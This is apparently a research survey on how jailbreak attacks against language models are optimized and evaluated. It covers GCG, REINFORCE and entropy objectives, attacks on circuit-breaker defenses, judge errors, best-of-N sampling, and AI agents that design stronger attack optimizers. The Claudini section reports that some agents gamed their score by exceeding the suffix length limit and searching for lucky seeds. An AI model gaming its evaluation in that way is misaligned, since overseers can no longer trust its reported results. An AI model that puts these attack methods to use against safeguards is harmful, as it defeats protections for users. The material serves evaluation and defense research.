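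A classifier returns one label, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time. Evaluators must check whether the reply provides what the attacker requested, because they can't determine success by comparing two logits, as with a classifier. They usually use another language model, called a judge, for this check.

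### Searching over tokens

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, in 2023, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the representative token-level attack. In outline, each step does the following:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix.
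2. Use it to propose many new suffixes, each with one token swapped.
3. Run the model on all of them and keep the one with the lowest loss.

GCG uses the gradient only to propose token swaps because the gradient predicts their effect poorly. It extrapolates the change in the loss along a straight line from one token's internal representation to another's, and the two may be far apart. Even the best proposed swap can make the suffix worse, so GCG, like PGD, should return the best point it visited rather than the last.

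PGD also has a version for text. It lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, takes gradient steps on the weights, and rounds the mixtures to real tokens.

### The affirmative-response objective

Ideally, an attack would maximize the total probability of all replies that fulfil the request. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls this the oracle objective. Nobody can compute it, because there are too many such replies.

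Most attacks therefore choose one compliant opening in advance, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If the opening has the tokens y\*₁ to y\*_T, and x is the request with its suffix, the attack minimizes

```
L(x) = -log p(y* | x) = - Σ_t log p(y*_t | x, y*_1, ..., y*_(t-1))
```

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At each position, the classes are the whole vocabulary, and the target class is the next token in the opening of a compliant response. The attacker hopes that once the model begins to comply, it will continue.

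However, p(y\* | x) is the combined probability of all replies that start with the opening y\*. Some of these replies answer the request, but others restate it and stop, or refuse in the next sentence.

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with 50 harmful requests on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled 800 replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on every model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, and instead gave the affirmative opening that GCG targets, followed by an incomplete or useless answer. One such reply answered a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice.

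Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and useless answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the opening into the model's reply, which amounts to reducing the loss to zero. The refusals disappeared, but the attack success rate was not much higher than with GCG. A better optimizer can't solve this problem, because even the lowest possible loss often doesn't produce a harmful answer.

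The opening may also be unnatural for the model. Llama 3 often begins its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues changed the target to match, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

Optimizing for a fixed opening also does not reward harmful replies that begin differently. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) argues that the search therefore explores only a narrow part of the harmful replies a model could give.

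The loss is still useful, however. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimizers in *TROPT*, an open-source toolkit for such attacks, and found that those reaching lower losses also tended to have higher attack success rates. A very high loss usually means the model is still refusing, so lowering it helps at first. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit ends once the model gives the opening.

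### Consistency

An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommended consistent losses for attacks on image defenses. The image margin loss is consistent where it matters most, because it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image.

The affirmative-response objective isn't consistent. Take two suffixes for the same request:

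| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target opening | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful replies among those with that opening | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful replies among all others | 0% | 40% |
| Loss | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Overall probability of a harmful reply | 4.5% | 36.5% |

The attack prefers suffix A, although suffix B is eight times as likely to produce a harmful reply.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case similar to suffix A. GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

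### Expected harm as the objective

Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with a judge's score R(y) between 0 and 1 for each reply y. The attack then maximizes the expected score over the model's own replies:

```
J(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y)
```

If R(y) is the true probability that reply y is harmful, then J(x) is the probability of getting a harmful reply, so the objective is consistent. J is 0.045 for suffix A and 0.365 for suffix B.

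The sum runs over every possible reply, so the attack has to estimate its gradient from samples. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

```
∇J(x) = Σ_y R(y) ∇p(y | x)
      = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x)
```

The last line is an average over replies drawn from the model. The attack can therefore sample a few replies, score them, and weight the gradient of each one's log-probability by its score. It doesn't need a gradient through the judge. This method, REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning, where it normally changes a model's weights, but here it changes only the prompt.

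With only a few samples, the estimate is noisy. Geisler and colleagues reduce the noise by comparing each reply's score with the average score of the other replies, which gives the leave-one-out estimator. For K replies,

```
∇J(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ_i [ R(y_i) - (1/(K-1)) Σ_(j≠i) R(y_j) ] ∇log p(y_i | x)
```

Subtracting this average doesn't bias the estimate. The average doesn't depend on y_i, and ∇log p(y_i | x) averages to zero over the model's replies because their probabilities always add up to 1.

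Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average score of the other three. That average is 0.1 for the first reply and about 0.37 for each of the rest, so the weights are 0.8, −0.27, −0.27 and −0.27. The attack makes the first reply more likely and the other three less likely.

If the model refuses every time, all the scores are zero and so are the weights. The search then has no direction, just as when an attack on a classifier measures only whether the classifier errs. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the average they subtract from the scores, so that the attack at least moves away from the refusals it has seen.

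The affirmative-response objective is a special case of this method. Suppose the sampler always returns the fixed opening y\*, and the attack gives it a score of 1 without using a judge. With one sample and no baseline to subtract, the estimate becomes ∇log p(y\* | x), which is the direction that lowers the affirmative loss. This estimate of ∇J is biased because y\* isn't sampled from the model's distribution and no judge scores it.

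Geisler and colleagues' practical version is also biased, though less so. It uses up to four replies: a fixed seed reply (normally the affirmative opening), the reply made of the most likely token at each position, one random reply, and a harmful reply found earlier in the search. The seed always gets a score of at least 0.5. They acknowledge that the loss isn't strictly consistent, because the replies and their weights change between steps. This makes losses from different steps hard to compare.

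### Results

The main tests used 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own judge. The table shows attack success rates for GCG and the text version of PGD.

| Model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
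| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

On Llama 3 8B, changing the objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate. It also made GCG look better than PGD on that model, where PGD had looked better before. Under GCG, the order of the models stayed the same except that the two Gemma models swapped places.

Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defense that trains the model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the affirmative objective and 23% with REINFORCE. The success rate was 50% when the seeds were harmful replies from earlier attacks on the undefended model. The 50% figure covers only requests for which such a reply existed, so the 2% and 50% rates were measured on different sets of requests.

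GCG uses its objective twice, first to propose token swaps and then to choose among them. In tests on Llama 3 8B, the objective mattered more for choosing swaps than for proposing them. Proposing swaps at random and choosing among them with the REINFORCE objective worked far better than ordinary GCG. Proposing swaps with the gradient of the affirmative objective also worked well, as long as the REINFORCE objective was used to choose among them. This is probably because GCG tries so many swaps at each step that the right one is often included.

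### The target text or the loss

The REINFORCE results don't show whether the affirmative objective fails because of its formula or its target text. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested changes to each separately, using the same optimizer throughout, on one model (Gemma 3 12B) with 15 harmful requests and three random seeds. They then added each suffix to 100 new requests and averaged the success, so their figures measure how well an attack transfers across requests.

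One change replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss for each token. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, write it as

```
max( 0, max_(v≠y*_t) z_(t,v) - z_(t,y*_t) + κ )
```

where z_(t,v) is the logit of token v at position t. The loss reaches zero once the target token leads every other token by κ, so the attack stops working on tokens it has already secured.

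Median transfer was slightly lower with this loss than with plain cross-entropy. Adding a term that increases the model's attention to the suffix didn't help either.

On images, the margin loss helped partly because it doesn't push towards several wrong classes at once. A language-model attack mostly avoids that problem because it aims for one chosen token. A low enough cross-entropy also guarantees that this token is the model's first choice, so cross-entropy is a reasonable way to force a given text.

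Changing the target text worked much better. For each request, Ben-Tov and Sharif used the start of an answer from a copy of the model with its refusals removed. This raised the median transfer to more than 1.5 times the baseline. Matching the copy's token probabilities instead of its exact words gave a similar gain, which again suggests that the form of the loss matters less than the text.

This comparison used only 45 runs per method on one model, so small differences mean little. Some differences also depend on the setup. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized each suffix on ten requests at once, the attention term raised the median to about 1.5 times the baseline, while the new targets raised it to about 2.9 times.

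In the control runs, a handwritten jailbreak prompt with no optimized suffix succeeded on 72% of the new requests, and optimization added at most about six points. An evaluator who reported only the combined attack could wrongly credit the optimizer with success that came almost entirely from the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues had already shown that attacks succeed more often with better target text. They generate candidate response openings with models that don't refuse, then keep those that the attacked model is relatively likely to produce and tends to follow with a complete answer. The attack can also target several openings at once by maximizing their total probability. On Llama 3, the new openings raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70%.

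Geisler and colleagues tested these openings with both objectives, so the effect of the target text can be compared with that of REINFORCE.

| Model | Affirmative, standard opening | Affirmative, model-specific opening | REINFORCE, standard opening | REINFORCE, model-specific opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 70% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 14% | 23% | 48% |

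On the ordinary model, a better fixed opening achieves nearly all of the gain that REINFORCE does. This fits Ben-Tov and Sharif's results, because REINFORCE also keeps cross-entropy as its basic loss. REINFORCE applies that loss to several replies, with positive or negative weights, and replaces most of them as the search proceeds. In another test on Llama 3 8B, adding a random reply to the fixed opening didn't help, but adding a harmful reply found during the search raised the attack's success rate from 34% to 56%. Adding the model's most likely reply raised it further, to 73%.

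The fixed target text therefore seems to be a larger problem than the form of the loss. But with circuit breakers, a better fixed opening isn't enough. The openings came from the undefended model, while an attack that updates its targets can adapt to what the defended model is likely to write.

### Two-stage losses

An attack can also keep the fixed opening and penalize failures that come after it. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. The first raises the probability of the opening and lowers the probability that a refusal follows it. The second begins once the model produces the opening. It penalizes whatever continuation the model currently gives, because the attacker doesn't know what a harmful answer would look like. If refusals return, the attack goes back to the first stage.

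This resembles the negative weights in REINFORCE, but the loss includes no judge to identify harmful continuations. The second stage could therefore push the model away from one.

In a test on Llama 2 7B, success rose from 65% to 100% when Xu and colleagues added the first stage and changed the target opening at the same time. The earlier opening was meant to make the model say that its output was harmful, which they argue conflicts with its safety training. The new opening could therefore account for some or even all of the gain.

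The success rate was already 100% without the second stage, so adding it couldn't improve the rate. It reduced the average number of iterations by 7%, from 261 to 243, but each second-stage iteration takes about 16% longer than a first-stage one. The second stage may therefore save little or no time on this model.

### Objectives on internal activations

Another approach ignores the output during the search and targets the model's internal activations. Earlier work found a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction throughout the model largely stops it from refusing. Cakar and colleagues look for a suffix with the same effect. If h is the activation at one layer and token position, and d is the refusal direction, their basic loss is

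```
( h · d / ||d|| )²
```

They either apply it at a single layer and position or average it over all layers and positions. They compared these losses with GCG in short runs on Llama 2 7B and scored the replies in several ways. The first column below counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and the second uses the HarmBench judge.

| Method | No refusal phrase | HarmBench judge |
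|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Activation loss, one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Activation loss, all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed from the model | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing the direction everywhere works best, but this rests on the first column, which measures success by matching phrases. Phrase matching gives a 39% success rate even with no attack. In a separate test with a different attack, it gave a 100% success rate on the smallest Gemma 3 model because the model's replies had become incoherent. In the judge's ratings, no suffix worked on more than 4% of requests, and the broadest loss did slightly worse than the narrowest.

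The last row shows the direction does matter for refusal. The suffixes may have failed because they couldn't suppress it enough in such short runs, or because they disturbed the model in other ways. Either way, a low activation loss doesn't guarantee a harmful reply, so this objective is no more consistent than the affirmative one. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a similar term to cross-entropy, the median transfer rose only slightly.

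### Using a judge as the objective

REINFORCE avoids many of these problems by optimizing the judged harm directly, but each step takes longer. On one GPU, a GCG step on Llama 3 8B took 1.3 seconds with the affirmative objective and between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds with REINFORCE. The judge took at most 0.6 seconds of that, and most of the extra time went into generating long replies and calculating their probabilities under every proposed suffix. Even so, REINFORCE usually had a higher success rate than ordinary GCG after the same running time.

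A judge's score also gives the search little guidance. Geisler and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a nearly harmful reply scores about the same as a flat refusal. They therefore also score shortened versions of each reply, in case an early part is harmful but the whole is not.

More seriously, judges make mistakes. Using their own labels as the reference, Zhu and colleagues found that three judges overestimated attack success by up to 30 percentage points. On Gemma 2, a true success rate of 10% appeared to be nearly 40%. The judges recognized outright refusals but often counted incomplete, off-topic or sarcastic answers as successes.

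An attack that optimizes a judge's score can find the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies. If the search scores 100 independent harmless replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Geisler and colleagues' PGD experiments show signs of this. They used a judge based on Mistral 7B during the attack and afterwards also scored the replies with HarmBench's main judge, based on Llama 2 13B. In the table, both judges score replies of the same length.

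| Model | Affirmative, attack's judge | Affirmative, other judge | REINFORCE, attack's judge | REINFORCE, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66% | 58% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52% | 54% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 55% | 60% | 48% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 84% | 80% | 97% | 90% |

The affirmative attack doesn't optimize either judge's score, and the two judges' scores for it differ by only 3 points on average. When the attack optimizes the first judge's score, that score is about 13 points higher than the second judge's. On Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE scores lower than the affirmative objective under the second judge. With longer replies, which the main results use, REINFORCE is ahead again, at 69% to 57%. Most of its advantage therefore remains when the judge changes, but the size of that advantage depends on the judge and the length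 of the reply.

The GCG results have no such check, because the same judge guided the attack and scored it. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and found no systematic errors. But in one of the successes they print, the model is asked how to download torrents without getting caught, and it advises the user to choose legal content. The printed reply stops after six lines, so the rest may be more harmful.

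In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) sample new target replies from the attacked model in every round and pick the best with a scorer for harmfulness, relevance and similar qualities. They report 100% success on 40 models, and on four of these the best earlier attacks averaged 53.2%. However, they measure every attack's success with a scorer that uses nearly the same criteria. Only their attack selected its targets by those criteria, so part of the difference may come from the scorer's mistakes.

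Measured robust accuracy can only be too high for an image classifier, but a language model can look more robust than it is because the attack was weak, or less robust because the judge counted harmless replies as successful attacks. Evaluators should therefore score the final replies with a judge that the attack didn't use, and check a sample of the supposed successes by hand.

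## Compute, sampling and repeated attempts against language models

After choosing an objective and a judge, an evaluator still has to decide how much computation the attack may use and how many replies it may collect. Either choice can change the measured attack success rate as much as the objective does.

### Counting arithmetic operations

As with attacks on images, the number of steps is a poor measure of how much compute an attack uses. One step of GCG typically runs the model on 512 candidate suffixes. One step of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, generates only a few short texts.

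Running time isn't a much better measure, because it depends on the code and the hardware. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their version of GCG and a popular one for 500 steps with the same settings. Both reached about the same loss, but one took 60 minutes on average and the other took 149.

Researchers therefore often count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that the model's calculations require. A common approximation is

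```
forward pass  = 2 × parameters × tokens
backward pass = 4 × parameters × tokens
```

A forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating gradients adds about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Llama 3.1 8B has about 7.5 billion parameters outside its embedding layer, so generating a 256-token reply takes 2 × 7.5 billion × 256, or about 3.8 × 10¹², operations.

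*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare one step of each of five attacks with one such reply. BEAST builds a suffix by beam search, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in replies |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| GCG with the REINFORCE objective | 392 |

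FLOPs don't fully capture how long an attack takes or how much it costs. A model generates its reply one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently, so sampling is only as fast as the table suggests if the evaluator generates many replies at once. An attacker who pays for access to a model may care more about the number of queries than about FLOPs.

### Fourteen optimizers at equal compute

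Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimizers in TROPT, limiting each run to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about as much compute as one run of the original GCG. They ran each optimizer against Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B on 15 harmful requests, with three random seeds per request. Every run used the same affirmative-response objective and a 20-token suffix. For each combination of model, request and seed, they ranked the optimizers by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

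Two variants of GCG did best. PAL had an average rank of about 3 and MAC about 3.5, compared with 4.5 for GCG. A difference has to exceed 1.48 ranks to be statistically significant, so only PAL was significantly better than GCG. MAC adds momentum to the gradient, while PAL changes how the search samples its candidates. PAL also tests 128 candidates per step instead of 512, so it can take more steps within the same budget, which may account for part of its lead.

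RAL is a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers. Its average rank was about 5, statistically indistinguishable from GCG's. GCG's gradient is only a rough guide to which token swaps will help, so this result is less surprising than it would be on an image classifier, where a gradient-free attack matching a gradient attack is a warning sign of gradient masking.

The ranking depends somewhat on the compute budget. The ranking at a third of the operations had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking at the full budget, but at a thirtieth the correlation was only 0.58. Beam-search methods did relatively well at small budgets because they lower the loss quickly and then stop improving. Some also finish by design after less than a tenth of the full budget, so methods with the same limit used different amounts of compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used settings from the original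 papers, and tuning those settings for each model could change the ranking again.

### Why loss can rank optimizers but mislead on a request

Ben-Tov and Sharif also had a judge score the replies. The optimizers' ranking by loss correlated at 0.90 with their ranking by judged success. That seems to conflict with the evidence that a model can give the affirmative opening and then not give a harmful answer.

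The correlation compares averages over many requests. Suppose three optimizers obtain the target opening on 10%, 50% and 90% of requests, 30% of the replies with that opening are harmful, and all replies without it are harmless. The optimizers' success rates are then 3%, 15% and 27%. Ranking them by loss gives the right order, but on any single request, a suffix that obtains the opening still fails 70% of the time.

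The 14 optimizers also differ greatly in strength. HotFlip, the oldest, was significantly worse than all the others. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between attacks that rarely get past a refusal and attacks that often do. The correlation gives less reason to trust a small difference in loss between two strong attacks, or to choose between two suffixes for the same request by loss alone.

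### Spending compute on replies

Many attacks optimize a prompt for hundreds of steps, but the evaluator then tests it with a single greedy reply, in which the model picks the most probable token at every position. The evaluator counts a refusal as a failed attack. Deployed models usually sample their replies, however, so a prompt that normally gets a refusal may sometimes get a harmful answer.

Suppose a prompt produces a harmful reply 2% of the time. One reply will probably be harmless. Over 50 independent replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

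```
1 - (1 - 0.02)^50 = 0.64
```

Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as dividing a fixed amount of compute between improving the prompt and sampling replies. With GCG, 250 steps use as much compute as sampling about 23,000 replies, so cutting five of those steps frees enough compute for 460 replies. An attack with two steps and 100 replies uses about one-eightieth of the compute of an attack with 250 steps and a single reply.

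They ran the five attacks in the table on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. They saved the prompts from every step and sampled replies to each, so they could later test different ways of dividing compute between attack steps and sampled replies. At equal compute, sampling raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. The best division used 100 to 200 replies and reached the same level of harm as the usual method with up to 100 times less compute. Sampling at the end, throughout the run or only over the last few steps gave similar results.

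The gain comes from the number of replies. Across all the experiments, a single greedy reply was harmful 16.4% of the time and a single sampled reply 14.1%, which isn't a significant difference.

Sampling more replies per request can also change which model looks safer. After 250 steps of GCG, the success rate with one reply was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, Gemma gave at least one harmful reply to 87% of requests, compared with 79% for Llama.

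Beyer and colleagues also examined what the optimization itself achieved. The judge's scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant replies that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful replies. These groups persisted throughout the attacks, and the distribution of scores changed fairly little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as the attack ran. AutoDAN's handwritten prompts already worked so well on two of the models that they left little to improve.

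Even GCG mainly reduced the number of refusals. On three of the four models, the share of non-refusing replies that were harmful hardly changed. The REINFORCE objective, which rewards harm directly, produced the same pattern, even when the attack used the same judge as the final evaluation. The pattern therefore may not be due to the affirmative-response objective, which rewards only the opening of a reply, and Beyer and colleagues couldn't explain it.

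If an attack collects a reply at every step, much of its success may come from the extra tries. PAIR collected 20 replies in its 20 steps, so comparing it with one reply from GCG would give PAIR an advantage unrelated to the quality of its prompts.

### The entropy objective

If the attacker is going to sample many replies, the prompt doesn't have to make a harmful reply the most likely one. Beyer and colleagues propose an objective that only makes the model's first token less predictable. It maximizes the entropy

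```
H = - Σ_v p(v) log p(v)
```

where p(v) is the probability that the reply begins with token v. The sum leaves out control tokens, such as those that would end the reply. The objective needs no target text and no judge.

Suppose a model's refusals begin with "I". The model gives this token a probability of 99% after one prompt and 40% after another, where the remaining 60% is spread over dozens of other words. The greedy reply begins with "I" in both cases, so a single greedy test doesn't distinguish the prompts. In 50 sampled replies, the first prompt usually produces none or one that begins differently, and the second produces about 30. Some of those may answer the request.

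The table shows attack success rates after 250 steps of GCG with each objective. The last model was also trained to return to a refusal after starting a partly compliant response.

| Model | Affirmative, 1 reply | Entropy, 1 reply | Affirmative, 50 replies | Entropy, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
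| Llama 2 7B with extra training | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With one reply, the entropy objective is worse on every model, so an evaluator who compared the objectives only on single replies would have rejected it. With 50 replies, it is slightly better on two models and somewhat worse on the others.

The entropy objective also works quickly. After only five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate over 50 replies was 64% with the entropy objective and 46% with the affirmative objective. The rate over 50 replies was also 46% with no suffix at all, so the five affirmative steps apparently added nothing to plain sampling.

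### What success after N tries means

An attack success rate after N tries usually counts a request as broken if at least one of the N replies is harmful. The chance p that one try succeeds varies between requests, as it does between images when an attack uses restarts, so putting the average p into 1 − (1 − p)^N overstates the success rate over the whole set of requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how p is spread over the requests and use this to predict success at large N. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large n and N, this gives

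```
unbroken after N tries ≈ (unbroken after n tries) × (n/N)^α
```

The exponent α describes how many requests have a p close to zero. If an attack still fails on 40% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.3, it should still fail on about 20% after 1,000.

They tested this with three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 HarmBench requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method assumes that a request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed.

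The beta distribution instead assumes that every request has some chance of breaking, so the predicted number of survivors approaches zero as N grows. The results support extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000, but if some requests never break, predictions for much larger N could greatly overstate how many do.

Feng and colleagues also found that which attack works better depends on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 tries the random attack had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 tries it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

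The number of replies an attack gets, N, varies widely across published evaluations. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG typically gets one reply, PAIR up to 90, and Best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries random variations of the request, up to 10,000. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attacks with different N to judging two medical treatments by the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other. Both rates may be accurate, but comparing them doesn't show which treatment is better.

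The number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) attacked Vicuna 7B with DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional story, and with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When each attack could collect at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The five-reply limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

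*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule to measure how reliable an attack is, counting a request as broken only if all N tries succeed. If each try succeeds 90% of the time, an attack with ten tries scores practically 100% under the usual rule, which requires only one success, and 35% under the strict one. Increasing N raises the usual score and lowers the strict one, so a report has to give the rule as well as N.

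Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several values of N and giving the unmodified request the same number of tries. Without that baseline, an evaluator can't tell how much of the success comes from the attack prompt.

### Judge errors add up

Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to mislabel replies, as does optimizing against its score. If the judge independently marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful reply would appear to fail on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each. Keeping that figure below 1% would require an error rate of about 0.02%.

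Nguyen and colleagues' results show how much the judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and sampled 100 replies to each. Keyword matching, which counted a request as successful if at least one reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, gave a success rate of 100%. A language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. With one reply per request, both automatic methods gave 0%. Repeated sampling therefore revealed a real weakness, but keyword matching gave a success rate more than twice that of the hand reading.

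Beyer and colleagues had two people label 400 replies that their judge had marked as harmful. The labelers agreed with the judge on only 59% of the greedy replies, and on 54% of those from sampled runs in which it had marked just one reply as harmful. Correcting for these errors lowered the success rate of GCG with the REINFORCE objective on Llama 3.1 8B from 68% to 66% with 50 replies, and from 37% to 29% with one. The one-reply correction looks too small, since 59% of 37% is about 22%.

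The correction barely lowers the rate with 50 replies because most broken requests have several replies marked as harmful, and only one of them has to be genuine. If the judge's mistakes are independent, five such replies are very unlikely to all be false positives. But a judge may misread the same kind of reply every time, such as one that restates a request at length without answering it. The true rate could then be well below 66%. Having a person check one supposedly harmful reply for each broken request would settle this more directly than a statistical correction.

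### The worst case over several attacks

Evaluations of image classifiers commonly score each example by its worst result across the attacks, but benchmarks for language models often report each attack separately. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of guardrails that filter harmful requests and replies, gives success rates for five categories of attack and their averages.

Averages leave out as much for language models as they do for images. The table below shows Nguyen and colleagues' main results for eight attacks under their stricter judge. The last column gives the range in which the worst case must lie.

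| Model | Average over attacks | Best single attack | Broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 30% | 30% to 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 50% | 50% to 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47% | 100% | 100% |

The ranges for the first two models are wide because the published rates don't show which requests each attack succeeded on. The 100% figure for Vicuna also calls for some caution, because the same language model wrote the prompts for that attack and judged the replies.

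Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the share of requests for which at least one tested configuration of an attack succeeds. For both families of attack they studied, the best single configuration failed on some requests where others succeeded. A developer who defends only against that configuration would leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

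Combining attacks also increases the number of attempts. Eight attacks with 50 replies each give the model 400 chances to produce a harmful reply and the judge 400 chances to make a mistake. An evaluator who reports the worst case therefore needs to state the total number of replies and recheck those the judge marked as harmful.

### Automated search for better attacks

The attacks in a benchmark usually stay fixed while better ones appear. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing optimizers and asked them to write better ones. The agents wrote a new optimizer, tested it under a fixed FLOP budget, and used the results to design the next. The agents changed the search algorithm rather than writing jailbreak prompts themselves.

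One target was an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests that the agents hadn't used, the best existing optimizer succeeded 47.5% of the time and the best new one 80%. In another test, the agents developed optimizers for forcing unrelated models to output random tokens. The best of these succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. Even after automatic tuning, the best existing optimizer succeeded on 82%.

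Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known methods. Agents that started with only GCG did much worse than those with the full library. Some agents also gamed the score. One exceeded the suffix length limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its score during development but not on new requests. Panfilov and colleagues therefore tested the final optimizers on material the agents hadn't seen.

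The low loss of the older optimizers was also misleading. The best of them fitted its suffix too closely to the one request used for development, so its loss was 0.02 on that request but 0.91 on new ones. The best new optimizer's loss was 0.13 on the development request and 0.23 on new ones.

Each search run against the safety classifier tested about 100 optimizers at 10¹⁵ operations each. That comes to about 10¹⁷ operations, a third of the budget for a single attack in the final evaluation. The total excludes the computation that the agents used.

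A defense's score against a fixed set of attacks can become outdated quickly, even if its developers ran every attack correctly. Panfilov and colleagues argue that automated search by AI agents should be the minimum test for any new defense, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what these agents can achieve. Their evidence comes from attacks with full access to the model's gradients, so it doesn't show how much the same search would help an attacker who sees only the model's replies.
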